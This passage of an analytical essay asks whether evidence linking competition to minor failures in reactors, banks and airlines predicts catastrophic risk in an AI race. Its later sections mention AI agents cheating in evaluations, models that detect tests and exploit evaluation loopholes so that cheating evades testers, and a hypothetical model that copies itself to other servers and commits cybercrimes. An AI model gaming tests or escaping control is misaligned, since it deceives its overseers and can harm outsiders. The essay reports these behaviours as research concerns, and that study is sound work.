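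A precursor can also reveal a specific weakness. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling because they misread what was happening. The reactor was at low power and suffered no serious damage. Much the same sequence occurred 18 months later at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and about half of the core melted.

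In a more recent example from Wheatley and colleagues, the 2011 tsunami also flooded Fukushima Daini, a four-reactor site about 10 kilometers from the one that melted down. Daini avoided an accident because it had skilled staff and one surviving power line. The official international severity scale runs from 0 to 7, but a near miss can score at most 3, even if it had a 10% chance of becoming a level 7 accident. Wheatley and colleagues calculate that such an event should score 6.

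They also find that a problem with little bearing on safety can be very expensive, while a serious precursor often costs almost nothing. A reactor owner who focuses on avoiding costly events may therefore overlook some of the most dangerous ones.

The weakness of precursor analysis is that it depends on the engineers' model. About 30% of the significant US precursors in 2000–2010 involved sequences missing from the plants' own models. Results for different plants can vary by a factor of 100, partly because analysts use different methods. In 1987, Dubin and Rothwell noted that estimates of the yearly chance of a meltdown at individual plants ranged from 0.0002% to 0.1%. They calculated from insurance premiums that insurers seemed to expect serious accidents at least 30 times as often as the regulator did, unless the insurance was very expensive to administer.

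The total can also depend on a few events. In the example above, two of the 22 precursors account for half of the estimated risk, so precursors reduce the problem of small numbers without eliminating it.

A comparison of precursors at sold and unsold reactors would be better evidence about meltdown risk than a count of fires, but it could still miss harm from competition. If owners cut training and analysts keep assuming that operators fail 1 time in 10, the estimated meltdown risk will not reflect that operators have become worse at handling emergencies.

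### Bank competition and financial crises

Economists have studied a similar question about banks. Systemic financial crises are rare, so most researchers use more frequent measures such as loan losses, or a solvency score called the z-score:

z = (return on assets + equity ÷ assets) ÷ standard deviation of return on assets

The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which returns would have to fall to wipe out the shareholders' equity. A bank that earns 1% on its assets, with equity equal to 9% of assets and a standard deviation of returns of 0.5 percentage points, has a z-score of 20. Suppose it starts selling insurance against a housing crash, and the premiums add 0.2 percentage points to its return every year until there is a crash. Its z-score rises to 20.4, so it looks slightly safer even though it has taken on a risk that could destroy it.

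Competition might encourage this by reducing what banks earn from ordinary lending and leaving them with less future profit to lose if they fail. But it also lowers the interest borrowers pay, which makes them less likely to default.

In their 2016 meta-analysis, *Bank Competition and Financial Stability*, Diana Zigraiova and Tomas Havranek collected 598 estimates from 31 studies. They found little relation between competition and stability on average, even after correcting for publication bias, but results depended systematically on how researchers measured both. The second finding matters more here because it suggests that the measures of stability are not interchangeable, so an average near zero could conceal harm on one measure and benefit on another.

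Studies of actual crises have fewer events to work with. In 2006, Thorsten Beck, Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Ross Levine published a study of 69 countries that had a total of 47 crises from 1980 to 1997. Countries with more concentrated banking systems had fewer crises, but so did countries with fewer legal restrictions on bank competition. A few large banks may still compete hard, so concentration is a doubtful measure of competition.

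In more recent work with a stronger design, Mark Carlson, Sergio Correia and Stephan Luck (2022) used a 19th-century US rule that required more capital to open a national bank in towns with more than 6,000 people. Banks lent more, took more risk and were more likely to fail in places where it was easier to open one. This is good evidence that competition can cause real failures, not just worse scores. But the failure of one bank is not a systemic crisis, and these banks operated without a central bank or federal deposit insurance.

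### How far a finding should move a belief

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that competition raises the risk of disasters, then reads a good study showing that competition reduces minor events. The study should lower that estimate only to the extent that its result would be less likely if competition did raise the risk of disasters than if it did not.

If minor events are expensive, firms under competitive pressure may reduce them whether or not competition increases disaster risk. Suppose a study was 80% likely to find fewer minor events if competition doesn't increase disaster risk, and 60% likely if it does. A reader who thought there was a 50% chance that competition increases disaster risk should then lower that estimate to 43%. If the two kinds of harm had the same causes and the firm paid for both, the 60% might be only 20%, and the reader's estimate should fall to 20%.

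A rise in minor events should probably be treated as stronger evidence about disaster risk than a fall. If competition makes firms neglect problems that cost them money every month, they probably also neglect disaster prevention, which they have less reason to work on. This doesn't apply when recorded minor events have increased only because firms report more of them.

A small chance of a large increase in risk can also outweigh a likelier improvement. Suppose that after reading the study, someone thinks there is a 30% chance that disaster risk fell by 20%, a 65% chance that it stayed the same, and a 5% chance that it tripled:

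0.30 × 0.8 + 0.65 × 1 + 0.05 × 3 = 1.04

The expected risk is 4% higher than before, even though an improvement is six times as likely as a deterioration.

Some statisticians have built this caution into their methods. In *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) calculate how well a surrogate predicts a treatment's effect under the least favorable assumptions that fit the trial data and that they consider plausible. If the surrogate and the outcome might respond in opposite directions, the method gives the surrogate little or no weight.

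To apply the results to a new population, Liu and colleagues have to assume that patients with the same recorded characteristics would respond the same way. They demonstrate the method by using the change in kidney function over 18 months to predict the change over two years, two outcomes that are much more alike than fires and meltdowns.

Hausman's findings should therefore make us somewhat less worried about meltdowns that begin with the kinds of equipment failure that also cause shutdowns. They should hardly change how worried we are about meltdowns caused by floods, or by an owner who keeps a reactor running when it should stop.

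### Measuring the path to a disaster

Researchers can learn more by studying the steps that lead to a disaster than by collecting more data on minor events. A causal model of failure shows which steps competition might affect. In the reactor example, suppose competition leads the owner to halve the rate at which the plant loses outside power, but cuts in training raise the operators' failure rate from 10% to 30%:

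0.05 × 0.001 × 0.3 = 1.5 in 100,000 per year

Power losses have become half as common, but the risk of core damage from this sequence has risen by 50%. A study that counted only power losses would report an improvement. A study that also tested operators in a simulator would have a good chance of finding the harm, because it could put them through hundreds of emergencies without waiting for real ones.

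That simulator exercise is a kind of stress test, which shows how a system responds to conditions too rare to observe. Regulators also stress-test banks by calculating their losses in a hypothetical recession. The results depend on who chooses the scenarios and whether firms can prepare for them. Jackson and Kunreuther point out that utilities knew the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's scenarios in advance and designed their reactors around them. The scenarios can also omit the risk that later causes a failure. The Federal Reserve's 2022 test for large banks assumed a severe recession in which interest rates fell. In March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank, which was not yet subject to the test, failed after rising interest rates reduced the value of its bonds and depositors rushed to withdraw.

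## Applying the findings to AI developers and to rival states

AI has no long record of disasters to study, so people who argue about an AI race draw on theory, expert opinion and evidence from older industries. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), an assessment by 96 experts, warns that competitive pressure may lead companies and governments to give risk management less priority. Too little competition can also be dangerous. The report lists market concentration as a risk because many people could come to depend on a single point of failure.

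The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) describes an "evidence dilemma." Governments that act early may lock in rules that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most capable models, but most such efforts were still voluntary.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks. "Competitive dynamics," meaning a race that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems, tied for the highest average severity. The experts gave it an average 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if current practices continued. The study's definition of a catastrophe includes losses of more than $100 billion, so the worst nuclear accidents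 would qualify. These figures are averages of opinion, and many of the experts had presumably read the same theoretical arguments about races.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), an article on whether insurers could make AI companies more careful, draws more directly on the industrial evidence. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, cites Rose's 1990 study of airlines as evidence that firms in financial trouble tend to be less safe, and notes that several mechanisms could explain this. He finds the evidence on competition itself mixed. One study found that firms in more concentrated industries invested more in pollution control, but later work contradicted it.

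This is a fair use of Rose's result. To conclude from it that competition makes AI dangerous, a reader also has to assume that competition lowers AI developers' profits and that a lack of profit is what limits their safety work. Airline data can't establish either claim.

### Checking each link of the chain

A safer way to transfer a finding is to check whether each link in the causal chain from competition to recorded harm exists in the new setting. A link that exists may still work in the opposite direction or depend on a condition that the new setting lacks. If a link is missing, the size of the effect in the original setting doesn't indicate its size in the new one.

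| Question | Airlines | Reactors | Hospitals | AI companies | Rival states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do rivals share a market or race for a prize? | Market | Market | Market | Both | Mostly a prize |
| What does safety cost them? | Money | Money and operating time | Money and staff time | Computing power and time | Time, and perhaps secrecy |
| Who bears the harm? | Mostly passengers and crew | Workers, neighbors and taxpayers | Patients | Users for ordinary failures, possibly everyone for the worst | Their own citizens and other countries' |
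| Can a regulator stop operations? | Yes | Yes | Yes, but patients need somewhere else to go | In few places | No regulator covers them all |
| Are failures visible? | Crashes are, lesser incidents only partly | Shutdowns are, meltdown risk is not | Deaths are, but hospitals treat different patients | Partly, as companies keep some models private | Often not |
| Could everyone survive a failure and learn from it? | Yes | Yes, at great cost | Yes | Yes for ordinary failures, perhaps not for loss of control | Perhaps not |

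Competition seems to affect safety spending differently at AI companies than at the airlines Rose studied, where it did so through operating margins. An AI developer with willing investors can pay for safety research while losing money, so low profits don't necessarily restrict that research. A race does make time and computing power scarce, and a developer has to divide its chips among serving customers, making models more capable and making them safer.

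The closest industrial parallel may therefore be the metal mines that Charles and colleagues studied, rather than the airlines. Injuries in the mines rose with the price of metal, because time spent on safety meant more lost revenue when prices were high. A developer that expects a huge reward for finishing first is in a similar position. By this reasoning, AI companies might be most careless when business is going well.

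The link from safety spending to the hazard rate is also less certain for AI than for airlines. Airlines in the 1980s had long experience of which maintenance kept planes flying, whereas AI developers are still trying to find out which safety research reduces the chance of losing control of a model. Trout points out that such research is an upfront cost whose benefits partly go to rivals. In theory, firms invest less in it as competition increases, because each has less output over which to spread the cost. This is less of a problem for airline maintenance, since every plane needs its own.

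The incentive is even weaker when the harm falls on outsiders. Customers who get bad answers can switch to another company, so competition gives developers a reason to fix ordinary faults. Trout contrasts this with a model that, while still in testing, copies itself to other servers and commits cybercrimes. The victims wouldn't be customers, and nobody could have avoided the harm by choosing another product.

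In a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, which Trout describes, a firm that could go bankrupt through poor sales takes too little care, while one that is more likely to go bankrupt from accident claims may take too much. AI developers who think they are more likely to fail by losing the race than by causing a disaster have the first firm's incentive to take too little care.

### Three ways to read the record

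Some of the best-designed studies support the view that competitive pressure erodes safety. Workplace injuries generally rose when outside shocks left firms short of cash, violations of safety standards increased after tariff cuts, and English hospitals with more rivals had more heart-attack deaths when buyers negotiated over price. All of this happened in countries with inspectors and courts. The AI industry has far fewer safety rules, and its buyers can compare price and speed but can't see the chance of a catastrophe, so competition in AI could well do more harm. However, most of the measured effects were modest, and US reactors, if anything, became safer.

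Overall accident figures support the view that competition is compatible with safety under a strong regulator. The accident rate of US airlines kept falling after 1978 despite a shortage of inspectors, and there is no sign that the reactor sales made ordinary mishaps much more common. This suggests that governments should build a capable regulator instead of trying to limit competition. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study seem to lean toward this view. When they assumed that governments and companies would adopt pragmatic safeguards, competitive dynamics was no longer among the risks they gave more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe.

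But this argument assumes a regulator that can halt operations, along with other favorable conditions that the 2001 study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission listed, such as decades of improving safety technology. So far, few of these conditions apply to AI companies. On September 29, 2026, six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Gan (2026) explains in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the accord commits them to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, but it is voluntary, sets no penalties and doesn't limit the pace of development.

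The remaining view is that AI differs too much for either argument to apply. The strongest reason to hold it is that researchers could study airlines, reactors and hospitals only because society survived enough of their failures to count them. Companies in those industries could also fall behind and recover the next year. Neither condition may hold in a race to build systems more capable than people. This is a good reason not to apply any of the numbers from those industries to AI, but a weaker reason to ignore the mechanisms, since AI companies also have managers who pay attention to what they can measure and staff who may hesitate to report problems. Rejecting the industrial record entirely also means giving up the reassurance it offers.

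People who hold these views could agree on almost everything about airlines and still disagree about AI, because they differ on other facts:

- whether a government could stop a dangerous project in time, including one that a company has not yet released
- whether early failures will be small enough to survive and clear enough to learn from
- whether the work that prevents a catastrophe also makes a product more reliable, as good maintenance does at a reactor
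- how much a lead of a few months is worth

### An experiment with an AI race

Direct evidence is scarce. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Players competed in pairs, each representing a company. In every round, both chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a larger immediate payoff. After the first five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2.

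A winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game:

chance of a setback = maximum risk × share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe

The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In a game of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always chose Safe would get 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe would average about 61 units each at a maximum risk of 10%, 27 at 60%, and 7 at 90%. Racing was therefore reasonable in the low-risk group, but in the high-risk group it would leave both players much worse off than if they had both played safe.

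From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted a lower rate at 90%. The rate was 64% in the 10% group, which the researchers added later. Players' general willingness to take risks, measured with a separate gamble, didn't predict their choices.

The main findings come from exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 players. In a simple model, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the other player had just done so. Someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 70% of the time. This large effect may partly reflect some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. In the type of regression planned in advance, which allows for such differences, the estimate was less than half as large as in a similar model without that allowance,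 and it fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

The evidence that falling behind matters is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind was associated with about one-third higher odds of choosing Unsafe next. The association was barely significant in one version (p = 0.048) and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest instead that those further ahead were more likely to choose it again.

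The experiment also cannot show whether competition increased risk-taking, because every player had a rival, leaving no comparison group. The setback harmed only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe could harm everyone. The experiment is best read as evidence that people in a race may copy a rival's risk-taking, even when both would do better by holding back. It is unclear how far this applies to a company's board with months to decide and billions of dollars at stake.

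### What recent race models assume

Economists have also built mathematical models of an AI race. These models show what follows from their assumptions, so the assumptions matter more than the results.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, adding firms shifts the industry's fixed resources toward speed and makes a catastrophe more likely. With enough firms, they keep racing even when the expected value of success is negative. In an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. The model assumes that every dollar spent on speed is taken from safety, so it leaves out spending that serves both, as maintenance may have done at US reactors.

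In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study when two profit-seeking firms would voluntarily slow down. They wrote it after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for "pacing the frontier" so that safety research could catch up. In their model, safety advances at a steady rate that the firms can't influence. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

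The result depends on how dangerous racing is. Suppose that racing makes both firms' profits grow by 10% a year, that keeping pace with safety makes them grow by 5%, and that the hazard rate is constant while they race. Keeping pace is then worth more to both firms if the hazard rate is above 5% a year:

hazard rate at which pacing becomes better for both = growth when racing − growth when pacing

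Racing is the only stable outcome when the risk is low enough, and pacing is the only one when it is high enough. In between, either can happen. Firms would therefore knowingly accept a moderate danger but not an extreme one. In this example, a hazard rate of 2% a year would not make them slow down, even though it would add up to a 33% chance of disaster over 20 years. The firms count only their own lost profits, which is the problem of limited liability in another form. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would slow down more readily if they also cared about harm to society.

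Gan estimates the speed and risk of a race between three companies, from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the companies race, they take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they follow a common rule that maximizes their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance is 6%. If only one company slows to the pace under the common rule, its rivals slow somewhat and the chance falls to 57%, which is only about a quarter of the improvement from the common rule.

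The racing figures are assumptions of this model. The 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the strength of competition so that companies would race at the assumed speed. If the chance of catastrophe is 25%, the common rule still reduces it to about 4%, but if it is below about 12%, no strength of competition makes companies race at the assumed speed. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the chance at 5% to 10%, although those estimates don't assume development at full speed. The common rule also leaves only 0.06% of computing power for making models more capable, and it is hard to imagine any industry accepting that.

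In Gan's model and in Fudenberg and Koh's, companies choose their speed but not how much they devote to safety. The models therefore can't show whether competition makes developers careless, which is what the airline studies tried to find out about airlines. In Gan's model, when every company has to devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, the companies respond by racing faster, and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 54%. If this is right, safety rules that don't limit speed will reduce the risk less than expected.

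The models also make different predictions about what happens when one firm holds back. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect competitors to slow down in response to a credible commitment. In Gan's model, rivals may slow down or speed up, depending on the size of the prize. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, a firm that has fallen behind always races to catch up. Observing how companies respond when a rival delays an AI model would help decide between these predictions, and researchers wouldn't have to wait for a disaster to do it.

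### Can frequent AI failures stand in for catastrophe?

Testers can easily produce many cases of AI misbehavior, which they can't do with nuclear meltdowns. For example, they could run several AI agents through the same 25 scenarios many times and find that the most honest one cheated in 1% of runs, another in 4%, and the worst in 60%.

A few hundred runs per model would be enough to distinguish a 1% rate from a 4% rate, so sample size would not be the main problem. But repeated runs of one scenario are not independent, just as deaths in the same crash are not, and 25 scenarios may not represent everything people ask an agent to do. The figures would also be weak evidence about the effects of competition. If one company had made both the 4% model and the 60% model, pressure on the company as a whole couldn't explain the difference.

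It is harder to judge whether cheating is a good proxy outcome for catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend and causes disaster. The two could share a cause, because training that rewards a model for satisfying a grader instead of doing the task may teach it both to cheat and to find more dangerous ways of getting high scores. Constant cheating is at least a sign that the developer can't fully control what training produces.

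A low rate of cheating is less informative, because other conditions for a valid proxy may not hold. Cheating annoys customers, so a developer has a commercial reason to reduce it, just as a reactor owner has a commercial reason to avoid outages. Competition might therefore reduce cheating without reducing the risk from an internal model that no customer uses.

Unlike aircraft parts, models may also behave differently when they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. The French formula for incident reports shows how this can make recorded rates misleading. Suppose a model cheats in 8% of runs and testers catch half of the cases, giving a recorded rate of 4%. If further training lowers the true rate to 6% but also makes cheating so subtle that testers catch only one case in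 ten, the recorded rate falls to 0.6%. That is a drop of 85%, although the true rate fell by only a quarter.

Developers also publish their own assessments of catastrophic risk. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned actions by Anthropic's deployed models contributing substantially to a catastrophe.

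The strength of a conclusion that risk is low depends on whether the methods behind it would have detected a higher risk. If they would have led to the same conclusion either way, it should hardly change anyone's mind.

Extrapolating from the models' record so far is also risky. An airline that has had no accidents with small planes over flat country has not shown that it can fly large ones safely over mountains. If AI models have been safe because their abilities are limited, their past record becomes less relevant with each improvement, and companies are competing to make those improvements.

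In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. It shared private material so that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, could review this argument. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Such criticism is valuable, but METR can only publish it and has no authority like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's power to order a reactor to shut down.

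### When the rivals are states

Most of the causal chain is missing when the rivals are governments. They have no ticket prices or operating margins and don't need customers to pay for safety research, so Rose's finding about profits barely applies to them. Bankruptcy also doesn't remove the most reckless competitors, as it can in an industry.

The remaining link is from fear of a rival to haste. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has written that "the free world's very survival will be at stake" in the race to artificial general intelligence. *Against racing to AGI*, which quotes him, argues that no country gains from such a race and that each would do better to seek cooperation. The two disagree largely about what winning or losing would mean. A government that thinks losing means subjugation will accept greater dangers than an airline would to gain market share.

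Mattias Polborn models this kind of contest in *Competitively Irresponsible* (2025). Players develop a dangerous technology to use against one another, and each decides how tightly to restrict it. Tighter restrictions reduce both the risk of catastrophe and the technology's power. In equilibrium, all players choose the same level of restriction, even if some are more worried about catastrophe than others. Development can be very dangerous even when every player would much rather lose than be wiped out. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan also proposes a race to move first as the reason the United States and China are speeding up their investment in AI, even though great uncertainty should make investors wait under standard theory.

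These models assume that governments see a large advantage in being reckless. Governments have one reason to be more careful than companies, because limited liability doesn't protect them from a disaster at home. But a government may give little weight to foreign victims. If a catastrophe harmed people everywhere equally, an American government that considered only its own citizens would count about 4% of the harm, and a Chinese one about 17%. Ramseyer made a similar point about government-owned reactors, whose benefits can go to voters who live far from the danger.

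Safety regulation also works differently for states. In Moses and Savage's formula, government surveillance was separate from firms' incentives. When a state runs its own AI program, the same government develops and inspects it, and no higher authority can stop two rival programs at once. The record of US airlines under the FAA is therefore poor evidence about states, even if it is good evidence about companies.

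Rival states have no common regulator, so restraint depends on what each side can see of the other's work. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. In their model, a slower pace is harder to sustain when new capabilities remain hidden for a time, because a cheater can build a larger lead before the other side responds. Gan's figures for companies give a rough sense of how much a lead matters, with three months multiplying the odds of beating a rival by about 1.25 and a year by about 2.5. Countries that could detect a violation within three months would have much less to fear from a broken agreement than those that needed a year.

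Stopping may be harder still if it is permanent. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) considers firms that want to stop only if their rivals also stop. When they can't observe one another well, they enter a war of attrition, where each keeps going in the hope that its rivals will stop first.

Accident records would also be less reliable. A US airline can't hide a crash, but governments have hidden serious accidents. The Soviet Union did not officially acknowledge the 1957 explosion of a nuclear waste tank at Mayak, in the Urals, until 1989. A government that admits to losing control of an AI system reveals a weakness to its rival and may have to stop work while the rival continues. By the logic of the French reporting model, having more to lose from reporting accidents encourages a government both to prevent them and to hide them, so a clean public record from a secret program would be very weak evidence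 of safety.
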